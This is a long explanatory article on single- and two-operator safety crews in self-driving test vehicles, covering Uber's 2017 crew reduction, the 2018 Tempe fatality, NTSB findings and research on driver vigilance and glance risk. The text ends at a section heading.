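# One-person and two-person safety crews in self-driving test vehicles

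## What the people in a self-driving test car do

A self-driving test car is a road vehicle used to test an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that steer, brake and accelerate the car without human control. The system is unfinished and its developers expect it to make mistakes, so one or two trained employees ride in the front seats to watch it and to drive when it fails. Companies call these employees safety drivers, test specialists, vehicle operators or mission specialists, and this section uses "operator" for all of them.

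The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described one such car, a Volvo XC90 SUV owned by the ride-hailing company Uber, in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber had added a roof-mounted lidar, which measures distance with laser light, along with eight radars, eleven cameras and twelve short-range ultrasonic sensors. It had also removed the third row of seats to make room for computers. The automated driving system (ADS) engaged only on routes that Uber had already mapped in detail. On those routes it did all the driving, including lane changes, overtaking, turns and stops at traffic lights, while the operator watched.

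### Why the cars carry people

In *Safety Drivers for Robocars*, Brad Templeton (2018) explains why developers test unfinished systems on public roads. A test track soon runs out of new situations. Simulators reproduce traffic fairly well, but they are much worse at reproducing what a radar or lidar would detect. And nobody would trust an empty car that had no record on real roads. In a comment on the essay, Michael DeKort disagreed, arguing that road testing will cause thousands of accidents once it moves on to dangerous scenarios, and that simulation should do at least 99.99 percent of the work. Developers now simulate a great deal, but they still test on the road with people aboard.

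Templeton defends the risk to the public with a calculation based on how often the car needs rescuing and how often the operator misses the moment. If the car needs real help every 13 miles, the figure he repeats for Uber at the time, and the operator misses one such moment in 1,000, a failure goes uncaught every 13,000 miles. Templeton puts ordinary human driving at about one police-reported accident in 500,000 miles. If every uncaught failure ended in an accident of that kind, Uber's operator could miss only about one in 38,000 and still match an ordinary driver. For a car that needs help every 80,000 miles, a figure Google once reported, missing one in six would be good enough. Many uncaught failures end harmlessly, so the true requirement is looser. The calculation's weak point is its assumption that the operator's lapses are independent of the car's quality, which Templeton himself doubts.

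In a driverless service, by contrast, nobody in the car has to watch anything. California issues separate permits for the steps toward such a service, which the NTSB listed in 2019: testing with an operator inside, testing with nobody inside, and deploying the cars for public use. A company that tests empty cars there must monitor them remotely the whole time, and must first have tested them extensively in controlled conditions that closely resemble the roads they will use.

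The industry's guidance for operators applies only when someone is in the car. SAE International, the engineering body whose definitions most of the industry uses, limits *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing* (2020) to tests that an "in-vehicle fallback test driver" oversees. *Best Practice for in-vehicle fallback test driver (safety operator) selection* (2019), from an industry group called the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), has the same limit.

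### The tasks aboard

Before driving, Uber's operators attended a daily briefing on the latest software, then checked the car inside and out, including the sensors, the cameras and the button that switches the ADS off. On the road, they watched for everything an ordinary driver watches for and for errors by the car. NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, a companion document to the accident report, gives examples of these errors, such as running a red light, straying into another lane or leaving the intended route.

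Someone also has to monitor the software. A screen can show what the ADS has detected and where it plans to go, so a person watching it may notice a mistake before the car acts on it. Screens vary in how much they show. While Uber's car was moving, its tablet displayed only the route, the car's movement and a few buttons.

In a takeover, the driver switches from supervising to driving by hand. Uber's operators could take over by braking, steering, accelerating or pushing down a red knob on the center console. Uber told them to keep their hands hovering above the wheel and a foot above the brake pedal, so that they could act at once and the posture would keep them alert.

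Some takeovers come with a warning. When the car neared the edge of its mapped area, a sound alerted the operator to get ready, and if the operator did nothing, a second sound followed and the car began to slow. A sensor fault could end automated driving immediately, with a sound at the same moment. In the dangerous cases, the software misjudges a hazard and no alarm goes off, because the misjudgment does not register as a fault. The operator then has to notice the danger unaided.

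Most interventions are less dramatic than that. He, Xia and Dai (2025), in *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles*, had observers ride in robotaxis in Wuhan, China, for two weeks and log every abrupt or abnormal event. Of the 452 events they logged, 367 were emergency braking and 85 were disengagements, in which the ADS stopped driving. Congestion caused most of the disengagements.

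Tagging means marking an event on a laptop or tablet so that engineers can find it later in the vehicle's data. Uber's operators tagged odd behavior by the ADS, problems with onboard equipment, and things outside the car that might interest an engineer, such as a stopped school bus. Someone also had to help with navigation and talk to the operations base.

One person can do all of this, or two can share it. Templeton traces the two-person crew to Google's early project, which took the idea from teams in the DARPA Grand Challenge, a robot-car race that the US military sponsored. Uber trained its operators for both roles, which it called "pilot" and "co-pilot" after the airline cockpit, where one pilot flies and the other monitors. The table shows roughly how such a crew divides the work.

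| Task | Driver-seat operator | Passenger-seat operator |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the road | Main duty, all the time | Between other tasks |
| Watch the software | Mostly by how the car behaves | On a laptop or tablet |
| Keep hands and foot ready | Yes | No driving controls |
| Take over | Yes | Can only speak up |
| Tag events | No | Yes |
| Navigate and call out road signs | No | Yes |
| Talk to base | No | Yes |

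When the passenger seat is empty, the driver also does the tasks in the table's right-hand column. Some of these tasks can be made simpler. Uber, for example, replaced the tagger's laptop with a simpler tablet before it asked one person to do both jobs. When two people are in the car, they divide the work less strictly than in the table. The passenger-seat operator can watch the road for a few seconds while the driver shifts in the seat or looks away, and Templeton thinks such short breaks are wise in any monotonous job. According to *SAE updates standards for AV test drivers*, SAE recommends two people in each test vehicle to manage the workload and keep each other attentive, with one free to focus on the road while the other enters data.

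### Why watching is harder than driving

The person in the driver's seat of a test car has to monitor the automated system for failures. The NTSB concluded from studies across several industries that "humans are very poor at this task".

Researchers use two terms for the problem. Vigilance decrement is the decline over time in a person's ability to notice and respond to something that seldom happens, and it sets in during a single drive. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021) traces the idea to Mackworth's experiments on radar operators in the 1940s and 1950s. Automation complacency, as the NTSB defines it, is a drop in performance caused by "less-than-adequate monitoring of an automated system", typically because the system rarely fails. It can grow over months of uneventful drives, so an operator may already be complacent when a shift begins.

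McWilliams and Ward report that most of the decline in vigilance happens in the first 15 minutes, and that performance then levels off over the next 30 to 90 minutes. The decline is most likely when the task is long and undemanding and the events to watch for are rare, which fairly describes supervising a good ADS. They cite an on-road analysis of a highly automated car that needed its driver only once every 150 to 250 miles. At 60 miles an hour, that is once every two and a half to just over four hours. Before 2018, Uber required a break only after four and a half hours of sustained driving, though it recommended one every two and a half hours.

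It is less clear why doing so little tires people. One explanation is passive fatigue, in which staying focused on a dull task uses up attention, much as a demanding task does. Another is that the mind wanders to something more interesting. Both may affect the same driver.

Complacency depends more on the machine's record. People are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail, and the NTSB cites evidence of complacency in air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (2023) lists contributing factors: the operator comes to see the system as more reliable, feels there is less to do, and believes the system can handle difficult situations.

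The trouble with Templeton's multiplication is that a car that needs help less often makes each lapse less dangerous but also makes lapses more common. Templeton suspects there is a "valley of danger" between poor systems and excellent ones, where a merely good car might be worse than either. Cruise control users stay alert because they have to adjust it every few miles, and a nearly perfect car would hardly need its users to be alert. He does not show that the valley exists or where it lies, but because it might exist, a falling rate of interventions does not prove that a company's tests are getting safer.

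Drivers whose attention slips are prone to drowsiness and distraction and tend to drift into other activities, according to *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* (2021). In a driving-simulator experiment, *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) found that people paid more attention to their surroundings when driving manually, and that their attention moved to devices such as tablets when the car was driving itself. People who trusted the automation more monitored it less. The shift of attention to devices is a problem for a lone operator, who also uses a tablet for work.

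It is unclear how well these findings apply to professional test crews. Of the 20 papers in McWilliams and Ward's table, 18 used simulators, and no drive lasted longer than an hour. Test operators are trained and supervised, and their wages are at stake. They also work far longer than an hour, on routes they know well. However, the review aimed to exclude experiments in which drivers could use a phone or do other tasks, so the declines in vigilance it reports occur even among people who have nothing to do but watch.

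### What a second person might add

Crew size became a public issue in March 2018, when an Uber test car with one operator aboard struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had begun to drop the second operator about five months earlier. In July 2018, Pennsylvania's transportation department asked companies testing above 25 miles an hour to carry a second operator or give a single operator enhanced training. The NTSB later found that Uber had removed a layer of safety by dropping the second operator.

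A second person could plausibly help in five ways, and each depends on something that may not hold in practice:

- The driver has less to do. A lone operator has to look away from the road to tag an event, even if only now and then. How much a second person helps here depends on how often that happens and how long each glance lasts.
- Somebody checks the software. A person who follows the screen may notice that the ADS has lost track of a cyclist while the car is still behaving normally, provided that the screen shows it.
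- A second lookout may see a hazard that the driver has missed. The benefit shrinks if both people tend to miss the same things, or if each relaxes because the other is watching.
- The passenger-seat operator can call out a warning. Without a wheel or pedals, that person can prevent a crash only through the driver, who must hear the words, understand them and react in the time that remains.
- Company may keep the driver attentive. Templeton thinks a driver is unlikely to "completely zone out next to their colleague", and the NTSB regarded the second operator as a reminder of the driver's responsibilities. But colleagues also talk, and a conversation can take a driver's mind off the road.

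## Uber's change from two operators to one, and back

Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, put two operators in each test car until the autumn of 2017. It then moved to one, and returned to two in December 2018, nine months after the fatal crash in Tempe. The federal investigation and press reports that followed the crash provide an unusually full record of why Uber made each change and what some employees thought of the first one.

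### The two-person crew

The "pilot" supervised the ADS from the driver's seat. In its accident report, the NTSB called the second operator an "event tagger", who followed the car's path on a laptop and tagged events for the engineers. In its operations report, the NTSB called this person a "co-pilot", whose listed duties were spotting abnormal driving, calling out road signs, helping to navigate and talking to the operations base.

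The difference matters because some of the co-pilot's duties must be done during the drive, while note-taking can wait until afterward. An engineer who wants to know why a car braked for no apparent reason can look up the moment in the recorded data that evening. Calling out a road sign helps the driver only if the co-pilot does it before the car reaches the sign, and spotting abnormal driving is most useful while someone can still correct it.

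The operator in the Tempe crash worked under both arrangements. Uber hired her in June 2017, when its rules still required two people in the car, and she began her training as an event tagger. On October 25, 2017, Uber switched her to working alone. By the time of the crash, nearly five months later, she had 152 hours of experience in cars driving themselves.

### Why Uber dropped the second operator

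The NTSB dates the change to September and October 2017. Morris (2018), in *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash*, gives October, following the *New York Times*. Route Fifty's *Uber Has Terminated Its Self-driving Car Operators In Pittsburgh*, a republished Quartz article, gives "around November". The dates are compatible because Uber removed the co-pilots gradually. Sorting Uber's incidents into "before" and "after" will therefore probably misclassify some from that autumn.

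Uber gave different audiences different reasons for switching to one operator. It told the NTSB that a new tablet had made tagging simple enough for the driver to do, and that having one operator per car would let it put more cars on the road. Shortly after the crash, a spokesperson told CityLab that staff could write up each intervention from the car's logs once it was back at base. A person familiar with the matter told Quartz that Uber had presented the change as an intermediate step toward having no operator, and had admitted that it would also save money.

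The tablet and the logs do not fit together well as reasons for switching to one operator. If engineers could get what they needed from the logs, the driver had no need to tag anything on the road. Yet Uber still told lone operators to tag events as soon as possible afterward, if driving conditions allowed, so the driver took over a reduced version of the second person's paperwork.

The "step towards none" argument has a different weakness. A developer judges whether a car is ready to run without a driver by how often the driver has to step in. Removing the passenger-seat operator doesn't help with that judgment, and it reduces the human backup without changing how much the software needs it.

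Uber's software still needed frequent human intervention. 12 News, summarizing internal documents obtained by the *New York Times*, reported that the cars were struggling to meet a target of 13 miles per intervention in Arizona. At an average of 20 mph, a car that just met the target would need its driver to intervene about every 39 minutes. Waymo, Google's former self-driving project, reported about 5,600 miles per intervention in California the year before. The comparison is rough because the companies drove on different roads, and Uber's spokesperson objected that the measure does not capture the safety of a testing program. Still, it is hard to find a technical milestone in these numbers that justified a smaller crew.

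Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, nevertheless wrote in a statement attached to the accident report that Uber had dropped its observer because "everything was going so well" and tagging had become easier. He called this automation complacency too. His account and the leaked documents may both be right. A former Tempe operator told CityLab that an hour or two could pass on the local loop without a takeover. Managers who looked at the familiar loops would have seen a reliable car, even though the Arizona fleet as a whole was falling short of its target.

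### What the second operator cost

Uber paid its Pittsburgh operators $24 an hour, plus benefits. If a test car averages 20 mph in the city, including stops, a second operator's wages add $1.20 to the cost of each mile ($24 ÷ 20). They would add $1.60 at 15 mph and 80 cents at 30 mph. Operators are also paid for briefings, inspections and breaks. If the car is on the road for six hours of an eight-hour shift, it covers 120 miles at 20 mph while the second operator earns $192, or $1.60 a mile.

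CityLab, citing the *New York Times*, reports that Uber's fleet had passed one million miles by September 2017 and two million by December. On the assumptions above, a second operator for the second million miles would have cost $1.2 million to $1.6 million in wages. By comparison, Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars* mentions that Uber lost nearly $1 billion in one quarter.

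Uber's stronger motive may have been to log more miles. Business Insider reported that the change helped Uber double the miles it could log with each pair of drivers. Two people who had covered 120 miles together in one car could cover 240 by driving separately.

Splitting a two-person crew puts more cars on the road only if there is a second car for the spare operator, and in Tempe Uber seems to have been shorter of cars than of operators. At the time of the crash, it kept 40 test cars there and employed 254 operators, divided into ten teams on staggered shifts. According to the NTSB's schedule, three of the teams were on duty at 10 p.m. on a Sunday, the hour of the crash. If the teams were of equal size, about 76 operators were on duty for 40 cars, or nearly two for each. Breaks, absences and other duties would lower that number, and Uber may have hired many of these operators after it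 switched to one per car. Even so, the figures do not suggest that a shortage of operators forced Uber to send people out alone in Tempe.

### Whether the second operator only took notes

After the crash, Uber's spokesperson told CityLab that the second operator, who sat in the passenger seat, had been there strictly to take notes. She said that keeping the car safe had always been solely the job of the operator behind the wheel.

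Two former operators, Ryan Kelley from Pittsburgh and one from Tempe who spoke anonymously, said that Uber had removed the co-pilots too early and that having a colleague in the car had helped keep the driver alert. Kelley told CityLab that co-pilots watched the sidewalks for anyone about to "dart out" into traffic.

Neither man is a neutral witness. Uber had dismissed Kelley for rolling through a stop sign, which he denied doing, and the Tempe operator for using his phone while the car was moving. Both were also speaking just after a death that made the missing co-pilot look important. But the Tempe operator was proud of the work and sorry to have lost it, and he readily blamed the driver in the crash for not doing her job. Uber had an interest too, because if the passenger-seat operator had never contributed to safety, removing that person could not have made the cars less safe.

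The duties that the NTSB recorded support the former operators' account. Calling out road signs helps the driver in real time, which a log cannot do. Spotting abnormal driving is more ambiguous, because a co-pilot might do it only to record it, but one who noticed the car drifting towards a cyclist would presumably warn the driver first.

Uber's statement is easier to defend as a claim about responsibility. Only the driver had a steering wheel and pedals, and Uber held only the driver responsible for using them. But a person can add to safety without being responsible for it, as a passenger does by shouting at the driver to stop. When Uber brought back the second operator, it formally made acting as a lookout part of the job.

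It is unknown how much of a shift the earlier co-pilots spent watching the road. Kelley's account shows that some of them looked out for hazards, but they also had a laptop to attend to and could not watch the road while typing notes.

### Warnings from employees

Some employees objected when Uber made the change. Morris and Matousek, in *Uber employees were reportedly panicking*, both repeat this from the same *New York Times* report, so they count as one source.

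A software engineer interviewed by Business Insider compared the merged job to distracted driving, "like watching their cellphone 10 to 15% of the time", though this was an impression and not a measurement. A safety driver was worried enough to email Eric Meyhofer, the head of the self-driving unit. A former engineer said the drivers felt that Uber was making poor use of them by having them drive in circles, and that their feedback changed nothing. The complaint about feedback gives Uber's decision some support, because if engineers were not acting on the operators' feedback, it would have been easy to decide to remove a person who mainly produced notes.

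The most detailed warning came from Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing operations. On March 13, 2018, five days before the crash, he sent an 890-word email to seven executives and lawyers, including Meyhofer and the unit's vice president of software. The Information's *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster* (2018) made the email public that December, and the other press accounts draw on that story.

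Miller wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because of poor behavior by the operator or the technology. *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (SiliconANGLE, 2018) quotes him as writing that Uber "shouldn't be hitting things every 15,000 miles", and reports his complaint that in February a car had come to harm on almost every second day. According to *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018), he also wrote that several operators appeared not to have been "properly vetted or trained" and that Uber seldom dismissed people for repeated infractions.

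Miller asked for two people in every vehicle. According to Packt's *Uber manager warned the leadership team of the inadequacy of safety procedures*, he wanted the driver to concentrate on the road while the other person monitored the software and logged its mistakes. He had worked on Uber's self-driving trucks, where he thought the safety procedures were relatively good. After a near-crash in November 2017, he had written a report and had urged the car team to investigate, and someone told him that such incidents happened "all of the time".

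Uber had been hearing objections to single operators since the previous autumn, though it could hardly have restaffed its fleet in the five days after the email. Miller left the company that month. Uber later said that its internal safety review had covered the information in his email.

Miller's request for a second person was one of several proposals, and his other complaints suggest that its benefit would have been limited. If Uber was hiring unsuitable people and keeping them after repeated infractions, the second person could have been unsuitable too.

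### What Uber's damage figures can show

Uber gave the NTSB a much milder account. Between September 2016 and March 2018, excluding the Tempe crash, it recorded 37 crashes and incidents involving test cars in automated mode. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car, 25 times from behind and eight times by sideswiping it. In two more, a passing pedestrian vandalized a stopped car. In one of the remaining two, the test car struck a bent post that leaned into its lane. In the other, the operator took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle and steered into a parked car.

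The 37 incidents average about two a month over the whole period, whereas a damaged car nearly every other day in February would mean 13 or 14 in that month alone. Miller's two figures are at least consistent with each other. Fourteen collisions at one per 15,000 miles imply about 210,000 miles in the month, which is plausible for a fleet that had recently covered a million miles in about three months.

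Miller's and the NTSB's figures differ even more for cases in which Uber's car was the striking vehicle. The fleet had driven more than two million miles by the time of the crash, so two such cases amount to less than one per million miles, compared with Miller's one per 15,000.

Uber and Miller were probably counting different things. Uber's list covers only crashes and incidents in automated mode, while Miller was counting damaged cars and blamed operators as well as software. Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) describes cars coming back from testing with damage, which could include scrapes that happened while a person was driving. Uber's disciplinary rules put hitting a curb in the mildest class of infraction, so a curb strike might damage a wheel but not be listed as a crash.

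Neither Miller's figures nor the NTSB's list separates cars with one operator from cars with two. Miller's figure for February 2018 comes from the single-operator period, and there is no matching figure from the two-operator period, so the rate of damage may have risen after the change or may have been the same before it. Marc Green, a human-factors specialist, therefore goes further than the evidence allows when he writes in *Death By Uber 4* that Uber removed the co-pilot and then ignored warning signs that this had led to vehicle damage.

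Dividing the 37 incidents by crew size also would not show whether a second operator made testing safer. An operator in the passenger seat can do little to stop another car from rear-ending the test vehicle, and the two remaining collisions are too few to compare.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, Rafaela Vasquez was operating a test car alone on an 11.2-mile loop through Tempe, a route she had completed 73 times in automated mode. The car hit Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across Mill Avenue outside a crosswalk. The automated driving system had detected Herzberg several seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted that she would cross the car's path. When it finally determined that a collision was imminent, it left emergency braking to the operator, as it was designed to do.

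Vasquez had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, and she looked up about a second before the impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph and killed her. Vasquez told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet, but its data showed that she had not touched it for about 19 minutes.

### What the NTSB concluded about crew size

The NTSB found that although the tablet had made monitoring less complex, the decision to use one operator "increased the task demands on the sole operator". The decision also reduced the safety redundancies (multiple safeguards against the same failure) that would have minimized the risks of testing on public roads. In its analysis, the NTSB described the second operator as someone who could detect a hazard and act to prevent a crash, and who also served as a reminder to the driver.

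The second finding concerns supervision. Uber had cameras in the cabins and could have checked afterwards on how its operators behaved, but it rarely did, so an operator working alone was in practice unobserved. The NTSB concluded that removing the second operator "exacerbated" the harm done by this weak oversight.

The NTSB concluded that Vasquez would likely have had time to avoid Herzberg or soften the impact if she had been attentive, but it did not claim that a second operator would have prevented the crash. It did not call for two-person crews in any of its six recommendations. It asked Arizona to require each developer to provide a plan for managing operator inattentiveness, but did not specify a method.

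The NTSB also based its findings on reasoning about the job, without comparing one-person and two-person crews. It could show directly that a lone operator had more to do, because that person now had to look away from the road to use the tablet. It only inferred that redundancy was lost. That inference is reasonable if the second person watched the road some of the time and would have spoken up, but the NTSB did not measure either.

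### The dispute over the cause

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to watch the road and supervise the ADS, which it blamed on her looking at her phone throughout the trip. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of adequate measures against automation complacency, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs as contributing factors.

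Green accepts nearly all of the NTSB's analysis but rejects this conclusion. The NTSB itself wrote that people are very poor at monitoring reliable automation, and Uber had sent Vasquez around the same loop alone dozens of times. In Green's view, her inattention was the predictable result, and Uber had far more time and knowledge than she did to prevent the death but had made matters worse by removing the co-pilot. He suspects that accident investigators use "probable cause" as a technical term for the last event that could have changed the outcome. Ordinary readers then take it to assign blame. He also doubts that every normal driver would have avoided Herzberg, and he argues that prosecutors should not have charged Vasquez.

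Green's objection to the wording is strong, but his argument that the inattention was inevitable is weaker. Monotony makes an operator's mind likely to wander, but it does not make an operator start a television show before a drive, against a rule she had been taught. Green also argues that Vasquez could expect the car to alert her in good time when it needed help. Uber's procedures did not provide for such warnings, and required operators to watch for hazards themselves and intervene in emergencies.

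The purpose of a second operator depends on which side of this disagreement is right. If Vasquez's conduct was the main problem, a colleague would have helped mainly because she would have been embarrassed to watch television in front of one. If, as Green argues, the job was one that no individual could do for long, adding a second person fixes part of the job's design. It doesn't fix all of it, because the second person would be watching the same uneventful loop and could become complacent too.

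### The return to two operators

Uber stopped all its road testing the day after the crash and closed its Tempe operation in May 2018. It then laid off about 100 operators in Pittsburgh and created about 55 posts for "mission specialists", who would be trained in both road testing and advanced test-track work. The former operators could apply for these posts. When Uber resumed road testing, it used larger crews drawn from this smaller, more selectively hired workforce.

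Uber published a safety report in November 2018, before it resumed testing. AASHTO Journal's *Uber Issues Safety Report in Hopes of Restarting Driverless Vehicle Testing* quotes an example of the new division of work. If the car reaches a closed road it cannot handle, the pilot in the left seat takes manual control and the co-pilot in the right seat reports the blockage.

Testing restarted on December 20, 2018, with two mission specialists in every car. The specialist in the driver's seat had to monitor the road and take control in an emergency, and no longer had to tag anything. The one in the passenger seat tagged events and acted as a "redundant monitor" of the road and the ADS, a role that Uber's spokesperson had said the earlier second operators never had.

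The old co-pilots had called out road signs and helped to navigate, but Uber now also trained crews to communicate. New specialists had at least three weeks of training, which included communication between the two crew members while the car was driving itself. Former operators who moved into the job had to complete at least 30 more hours, focused on driving skills and communication.

Pennsylvania's guidance on second operators did not require Uber to use two, because it applied only above 25 mph and Uber had limited itself to that speed. The NTSB called Uber's decision to use two operators a cautious approach.

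The second operator was one change among many, as the table shows.

| | At the time of the crash | From December 20, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Crew | One operator | Two mission specialists |
| Top speed when automated | 45 mph | 25 mph |
| Route | Several, including an 11.2-mile loop in Tempe | A one-mile loop in Pittsburgh |
| Limit on driving | 10 hours, with a break after 4.5 | 4 hours a shift in the driver's seat, with a break after 2 |
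| Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking | Off while the ADS drove | On |
| ADS response to an imminent crash | Waited one second, then braked hard only if that could prevent the crash | Brakes without the wait, even if only to soften the impact |
| Pedestrians outside crosswalks | No provision for jaywalking | Can predict that a pedestrian will cross mid-block |
| Cabin camera | Supervisors rarely reviewed the video | Sounds a chime and alerts a supervisor when the driver looks away |

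Uber had switched off the Volvo systems because their radar could interfere with Uber's own and the brakes had no way to prioritize one set of commands over another. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked out with Volvo which system should have priority.

### Why the second operator's effect cannot be isolated

Several of the changes in the table might have prevented the Tempe crash even without a second operator. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path with its own braking system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. In Uber's simulation with its September 2018 software, the car began to brake early enough to prevent the crash. Both companies had an interest in the results, and Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organization, staged the crash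 on a closed course with a dummy and a standard Volvo, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

The lower speed also helps, because a car at 25 mph has less than a third of the kinetic energy it has at 45 mph, and everyone involved has more time to react. If Uber's cars hit nobody after December 2018, the second operator could be the reason, but so could the braking, the software, the speed limit or the camera.

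The changes also affect one another. The four-hour limit on driving is easier to follow with two specialists in the car, because they can trade seats halfway through a shift, whereas a lone operator has to bring the car back or hand it over. Shorter driving spells may therefore be less beneficial without a second person aboard, and some of the apparent benefit of having that person may come from the shorter spells.

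There was also very little driving to learn from. When the NTSB published its report in November 2019, Uber was still driving only on the one-mile loop. Even at a constant 25 mph, a car would need 600 hours to cover 15,000 miles, the distance in which Miller would have expected the old fleet to hit something once.

The 2017 change is also hard to interpret. At about the same time, Uber replaced the laptop with a tablet, and in November it stopped carrying passengers. It was also hiring quickly in Arizona, increasing its mileage and revising its software. A rise in incidents that winter could have come from new operators or more driving, even if removing the second operator had no effect.

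A fair test would have randomly assigned operators to one-person and two-person crews in the same months, on the same routes and with the same software. Crashes are too rare to compare, so the test would have needed a more frequent measure, such as long glances away from the road or late takeovers. Uber could have made a rougher comparison using its cabin video. The cameras were recording by April 2017, months before the co-pilots left, so there was footage of drivers both with and without a colleague beside them. The NTSB analyzed Vasquez's glances on the night of the crash, but its report does not compare drivers' glances with and without a co-pilot.

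## Logging data while watching the road

When Uber removed the second operator in late 2017, the driver took over tagging data on a tablet. The most obvious benefit of a second person is that they can do the tagging while the driver watches the road.

### Tagging on Uber's tablet

Uber mounted the tablet in the middle of the dashboard, over the Volvo's infotainment screen. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, each of the three kinds of tag (outside events, odd ADS behavior and equipment problems) took one or two taps. The tablet blocked longer interactions while the car was moving. Uber wanted drivers to tag promptly but let them judge when it was safe to do so.

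When the driver took control from the ADS, two icons appeared on the tablet for ten seconds. Uber asked the driver to press one if possible: "Critical" if the situation had been potentially hazardous, or "Autonomy" if it had not, which usually meant that the ADS had just behaved oddly. The driver was then supposed to pull over or finish the route before reporting the takeover to a supervisor. Each shift ended with a debrief of 10 to 15 minutes.

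Under the procedure, drivers did not have to type or give long explanations while the car was moving. Its weak point was the ten-second window, which opened when the driver had just begun to steer by hand, perhaps with the hazard still ahead. Looking down was most dangerous after the takeovers that most deserved the "Critical" label. The procedure included the words "if possible", so the driver could ignore the icons, but they then disappeared and Uber lost the label.

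### What a short glance costs

Uber's car was traveling at roughly 44 mph as it approached Elaine Herzberg. At that speed, a car covers about 129 feet in two seconds. Uber relied on drivers to choose a safe moment to look away from the road, but Virginia Tech (2006) warned that drivers often cannot predict when it is safe to do so, because the situation can change too abruptly for them to react.

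The warning came from the 100-Car study, in which Virginia Tech researchers fitted 100 cars with cameras and sensors and recorded 241 people's everyday driving for more than a year. *An Analysis of Driver Inattention Using a Case-Crossover Approach On 100-Car Data* (Klauer, Guo and colleagues, 2010) compared the seconds before each crash or near-crash with ordinary moments from the same driver's trips, matched for time of day, day of the week and closeness to a junction. The results are odds ratios, so a ratio of 1.4 means the odds of a crash or near-crash were 1.4 times as high as in the comparison driving.

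| What the driver was doing | Odds ratio | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| A task needing one or two glances or button presses | 1.4 | 1.1–1.7 |
| A task needing more than two glances or button presses | 2.3 | 1.3–3.1 |
| Looking away for 2 seconds or more in a 6-second period | 1.6 | 1.3–2.0 |
| Looking away for 3 seconds or more in a 15-second period | 1.3 | 1.1–1.6 |

Uber's one or two taps fit the first row, and the second row shows why a limit on taps is sensible. The size of the effect is less certain than the table suggests. When Klauer and colleagues counted only events for which the driver was at least partly at fault, the ratio for the simpler tasks was 1.3, on the edge of statistical significance. With a looser comparison, using random moments from any driver, it was 2.1. In an earlier analysis of the same drivers, *The Impact of Driver Inattention on Near-Crash/Crash Risk*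 (2006), Klauer, Dingus and colleagues concluded that a simple task that takes one short glance raises the risk only slightly, if at all, while glances totaling more than two seconds at least double it. Near-crashes outnumbered crashes in the study by about nine to one, so the ratios mostly reflect the risk of near-crashes.

Even an odds ratio of 1.4 adds little risk if tags are rare. If a driver tags something every ten minutes and each tag raises the odds for six seconds, the higher odds apply to 1 percent of the drive, and the risk for the whole drive rises by about 0.4 percent. The software engineer compared the merged job to watching a cellphone 10 to 15 percent of the time. At two seconds a tag, a driver would have to tag something every 13 to 20 seconds to look away that much, so the engineer was probably describing something worse than tagging alone.

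These figures come from people who were steering for themselves. In a test car, the ADS keeps steering while the operator looks down, so most glances are harmless. But operators tag events when the software has just done something odd, and software that has misjudged one thing at a busy junction may be about to misjudge another. No one appears to have measured which effect on risk is larger.

The type of road also matters. In *In-depth Analysis of Crash Risk Associated with Eyes-off-road Duration* (2023), Han, Guo and Klauer used a larger set of recordings of everyday driving to work out when a driver-monitoring camera should sound an alert. The longer drivers looked away, the higher the odds of a crash. The researchers recommended a shorter limit on ordinary roads than on highways with controlled access, and wrote that drivers should ideally not look away at all at intersections. Uber's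 Tempe routes excluded highways, so its drivers were tagging on the kinds of road where the researchers recommended stricter limits.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that regulates vehicle safety, has set voluntary limits for screens that carmakers build into their cars. The U.S. Department of Transportation summarizes them as two seconds at a time and twelve seconds in total for any task. The actual test, in NHTSA's *Guidelines for Reducing Visual-Manual Driver Distraction*, is a little looser. Twenty-four people drive a simulator at 50 mph behind another car and perform the task once. At least 21 of them must meet all three of these limits:

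- No more than 15 percent of their glances away from the road last longer than two seconds.
- Their average glance lasts two seconds or less.
- Their glances add up to twelve seconds or less.

If a task fails, NHTSA recommends that the carmaker disable it while the car is being driven. A two-tap tag would almost certainly pass. But a task that passes can still add risk, because it can involve twelve seconds of looking away, during which a car at 50 mph travels 880 feet.

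The two-second figure has a weak basis. Klauer and colleagues trace an earlier industry version of the rule to a 1988 study in which 85 percent of drivers' glances lasted no more than about 1.9 seconds, which the industry rounded up. The figure describes what drivers usually do, not the point at which looking away becomes dangerous. Other studies suggest that drivers seldom look away for more than 1.5 seconds at a time. They look back and forth until the task is finished, so Klauer and colleagues argue that designers should also measure the total time.

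These guidelines did not cover Uber's tablet, because NHTSA (2013) limited them to equipment installed when the car was built. In 2016, NHTSA proposed a second set for portable and add-on devices. NHTSA wrote both sets for people who are driving, not for people supervising an ADS.

### The tablet in the Tempe crash

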